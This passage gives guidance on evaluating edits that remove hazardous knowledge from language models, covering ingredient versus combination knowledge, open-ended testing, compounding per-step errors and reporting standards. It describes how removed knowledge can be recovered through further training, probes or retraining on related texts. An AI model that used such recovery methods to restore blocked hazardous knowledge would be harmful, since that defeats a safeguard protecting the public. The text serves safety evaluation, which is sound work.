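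If the edited model fails on both an ingredient and the combination, the edit may have blocked the combination only by damaging the ingredient. Further training on the ingredient alone would test this. This case matters for hazardous knowledge because texts about legitimate ingredients are easy to find, and in the AND-clause networks, training on other clauses often restored the erased one.

An edited model may also retain knowledge of the combination when it fails questions about an ingredient, as the XOR calculation and some of the multi-step results suggest. Testing only the ingredients would miss this.

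Evaluations should include open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones. A model can eliminate wrong options without knowing the right answer, and an edit might disrupt its choice of letter without preventing it from writing out the answer. Open-ended answers are harder to score. Qian and colleagues note that automatic word matching rejects "soccer" when the expected answer is "association football". They used another language model to score the answers, but it can also make mistakes, so people should check a sample of its decisions.

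Longer tasks also show how small losses compound. If a task needs five facts and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently, it completes the task 59 per cent of the time. If an edit lowers accuracy to 70 per cent per fact, the model completes the task 17 per cent of the time, and if accuracy then recovers to 85 per cent, it does so 44 per cent of the time. An edit that has a modest effect on single questions could therefore obstruct a long task, and a modest recovery could undo much of that effect. The calculation assumes that the user cannot look up or correct a wrong step. For hazardous subjects, evaluators can use a harmless task with the same structure to avoid writing out a dangerous procedure.

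### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator who claims that an edit works should state what kind of access the claim covers: prompts only, further training through a company's service, or the weights themselves. For each kind of access, the evaluator should report how the original model, the edited model and a control score on hazardous, related and general questions, along with the number of questions and the error margins. Any probe results should include the layer, the type of probe, the number of training examples, and the same probe's score on the original and the control.

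When an evaluator tests whether further training restores the knowledge, they should report the whole curve of test accuracy against data and computing power, and say whether the test facts were held out from the training data. The hazardous training texts can stay private. For conjunctive knowledge, the report should give the share of items on which the model answers correctly about each ingredient, about both ingredients, and about the combination.

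If several tests apply to the same kind of access, the headline figure should come from the test that recovered the most knowledge, because someone seeking it needs only one method that works. The evaluator should also list the tests that failed and the effort put into each, so that readers can judge whether a stronger attempt might have succeeded.
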